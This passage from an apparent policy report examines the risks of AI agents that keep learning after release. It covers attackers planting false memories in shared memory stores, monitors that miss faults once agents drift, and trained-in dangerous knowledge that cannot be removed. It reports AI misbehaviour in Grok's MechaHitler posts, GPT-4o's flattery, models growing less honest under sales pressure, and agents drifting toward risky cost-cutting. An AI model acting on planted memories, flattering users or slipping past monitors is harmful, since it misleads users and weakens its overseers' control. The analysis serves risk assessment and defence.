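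A preference for long answers is harmless, and 20% is a large share. In a store of a million customer memories, an attacker would have to plant 200,000 to reach it. A single false memory could still matter if agents look it up for a rare and important task, because the store would hold few other memories about that task.

To remove a false memory from an agent, a developer may have to find and delete later notes that repeat it, as well as the original entry. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory (2026)* describes an assistant that had to work out how many days a user had spent on breaks from social media. The correct answer was 17, but an old memory gave 12, and the assistant had saved further notes that repeated the 12. When it searched its memory, those notes filled all five top places, and it still answered 12.

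Most harm of this kind will probably be frequent and limited. Pulipaka and colleagues found that memories promoting a product were among the easiest to plant, while memories that leaked data were harder. If each victim lost $500, an attacker would need two million victims to cause $1 billion in losses. A catastrophe is more likely if a corrupted agent controls something dangerous, such as a chemical plant, and nobody reviews its actions. The experiments show that agents save and act on false memories, but not that a false memory could reach such an agent through a store shared by customers or would get past the plant's safety systems.

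### Grok and MechaHitler

Grok's MechaHitler episode, which Mallen cites as a case of spread, began in July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X. xAI blamed an update that had made Grok copy the views of users it was replying to, including extremists, and removed it after about 16 hours. Within days, a newer model, Grok 4, also used the name. According to xAI, when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about MechaHitler and answered with that name.

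The posts served as an unplanned shared memory, and turning off the faulty update didn't remove them. The episode is therefore a real case of a trait passing from one model to another in public use. However, neither model is known to have learned anything lasting from it; the trait depended on what was in the model's context at the time.

The episode was also very far from a catastrophe. Grok posted offensive text, which can hurt people and encourage extremists, but it had no plan and little power to do anything except post. Everyone could see what was wrong, so xAI acted quickly.

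### Many agents failing together

Suppose 100 hospitals use copies of one agent to order drugs. Each copy learns that reserve stock often expires and that managers like lower bills, so it gradually orders less. For a year, all the hospitals save money. Then a drug factory closes, the hospitals all run short in the same week, and none can borrow from its neighbours.

The risk of a widespread shortage depends greatly on whether the failures are independent. If each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance of running short in a given month, and the chances are independent, the probability that ten or more run short together is less than 1 in 10 million. If all the agents have learned the same habit and the same event exposes it, there is a 1% chance that all 100 run short at once. The average number of shortages is the same in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at the average would see no difference.

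Agents could all go wrong at once because the developer gives them the same update. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o reached its users within two days. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention that rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model more likely to talk about goblins. Such an update affects every customer, including those who never chose the personality.

Agents that learn separately may also come to behave alike if they start from the same model and their customers reward the same things. El and Zou's sales experiments slightly support this, because two models from different companies mostly became less honest under similar pressure. But separate learning also makes agents differ. For example, a hospital that recently had a shortage may have taught its agent to keep more stock, and could then help the others.

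The safeguards can also fail together. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a developer usually adjusts its monitors to the version it released. Once the agents have changed, the same monitor could miss the same new fault at every customer. But a developer that finds the fault at one customer can correct it for all of them.

This chain has the least direct evidence. The experiments on drift and memory followed single agents or small groups, and none measured how often separately taught copies make the same mistake at the same time. The harm also depends on how many essential services let agents act without review, and on whether people can take over when the agents fail. A hospital would recover much faster if it still had staff who knew how to order drugs.

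### How the forms of release compare

A company can release a learning agent in several forms, which differ in who teaches the agent and what the developer can do after release. Trusted-partner access limits who the customers are and can be combined with any of the other forms. In the table, it refers to the usual proposal, in which the developer runs a strong learner for a few organisations.

| Form of release | Who controls the learning | How far a fault can travel | Whether the developer can reverse it |
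|---|---|---|---|
| Text memory private to each user | The user and the sources the agent reads, within the developer's rules | Usually one user's work | Yes, if it finds every copy of the entry |
| Memory shared across users | Everyone who adds to it, within the developer's rules | Every agent that reads it | Partly, because agents may already have acted on the entry or saved it elsewhere |
| Trusted-partner access | The partner supplies the work, and the developer sets the limits | The partner's systems, and the developer's models if lessons flow back | Mostly, while the agent runs on the developer's servers |
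| Weight updates on the developer's servers | The developer, using material from customers | One customer if each has separate weights, or all customers if they share | Yes, by restoring an old copy and losing what the agent has learned since |
| Downloadable learner | Whoever runs the copy | Anywhere the owner publishes or uses it | No |

Private text memory, the usual form today, consists of short statements about a user. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude insert these into later conversations, according to *PersistBench* (2026). A false statement can therefore affect many of that user's tasks, but it can't directly affect anyone else's.

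Sharing memory across users can let one customer's agent benefit from what another has worked out. *Learning from Others, Acting for You (2026)* proposes sharing general lessons while keeping personal preferences private. Its ethics statement calls for consent and for safeguards against leaks between users. Keeping preferences private would block many of the false memories in Pulipaka's tests, which were claims about a user, but a false general lesson could still spread. *Always-On Agents (2026)*, a survey, reports that harmful material spreads more easily among agents that share a memory than among agents with separate ones.

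Hosted weight updates give the developer the most control over learning, since it can decide which conversations to train on and when, but they are also the hardest to inspect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests keeping the parts of a model that hold safety behaviour separate from the parts that learn, so that customers can't train that behaviour away. Nobody has fully developed such a design. Wilf-Townsend is uncertain whether companies will keep hosting each customer's version or users will run their own, and this largely determines whether the developer can still step in.

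Trusted partners are few, and the developer can vet them, which greatly reduces the risk from malicious strangers. But they are likely to get the strongest agents, with looser safeguards, for the most sensitive work. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter dangerous knowledge out of a model and let the model look it up in a database only for trusted users. If the model is frozen, the knowledge stays in the database. But a learning agent at a vaccine company would absorb the knowledge over months of work, and the developer could no longer remove it by closing the database.

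The developer could still restore an old copy if it ran the agent on its own servers. It would also have to keep what the agent learned from the partner out of the models it sells to everyone else, even though that knowledge may be commercially valuable. Vetting an organisation doesn't vet each of its employees, as Anthropic's trouble with contractors showed. A partner is most dangerous if an employee turns malicious or a thief gets into its systems. There is no public evidence on how often that happens with learning agents, because such partnerships are still hypothetical.

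### What protects the public, and where it stops working

The agents that companies sell will often be weaker than the ones they keep, and customers usually give them fewer permissions than a developer gives its own research agents. These limits make a disaster caused by the agent's own aims less likely. They protect less against harm from false memories, which depends on what the customer has connected the agent to. For example, a less capable agent with access to a hospital's drug orders can do more damage than a more capable one that only answers questions.

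Public use also brings many observers, who exposed both MechaHitler and the flattering GPT-4o within days. Users are good at noticing a fault that appears in everyone's conversations, but each sees only their own agent's private memory, and a user who has deliberately taught an agent to help with a weapon won't report it.

A provider that hosts the agent can screen what it learns, or switch learning off for some subjects or users. It could let the agent learn only from exchanges that a monitor approves, as described earlier. This would protect strongly against deliberate teaching if the monitor could recognise what the user was trying to teach. Most customers' agents could still learn, but the provider would have to read more of its customers' work.

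Readable memories are easier to screen, but the false ones in Pulipaka's tests often looked like ordinary preferences, and an agent that followed one could seem to be doing what the user wanted. A person checking a long list of memories might miss a false one. Software that compares each memory with its source would be more likely to catch it, because it could trace the supposed preference to a stranger's document.

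Most of these protections disappear when people can download the learner, because the developer doesn't control the copies. The owner can read the text memories, but in cases of deliberate misuse the owner is the attacker. Outside observers learn only what the owner chooses to publish. Researchers anywhere can examine an open model and find flaws in it, but they can't make every user install a corrected version.

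The remaining protections are the model's own limits and defences elsewhere, such as suppliers who check what their customers order. Open models are still somewhat weaker than closed ones, and filtering is one of the few safeguards that stay in the weights after a download, so the dispute between O'Brien's team and Rosati's matters a great deal for open-weight learners. O'Brien and colleagues themselves regard filtering as only part of the protection. They expect an attacker's main difficulty to be finding good training material, since the data set and test they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

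Any such judgement can also go out of date. A developer might release a model after showing that nobody could cheaply teach it dangerous skills with the methods available at the time. If someone publishes a much better learning method two years later, people can apply it to the copies they already have.
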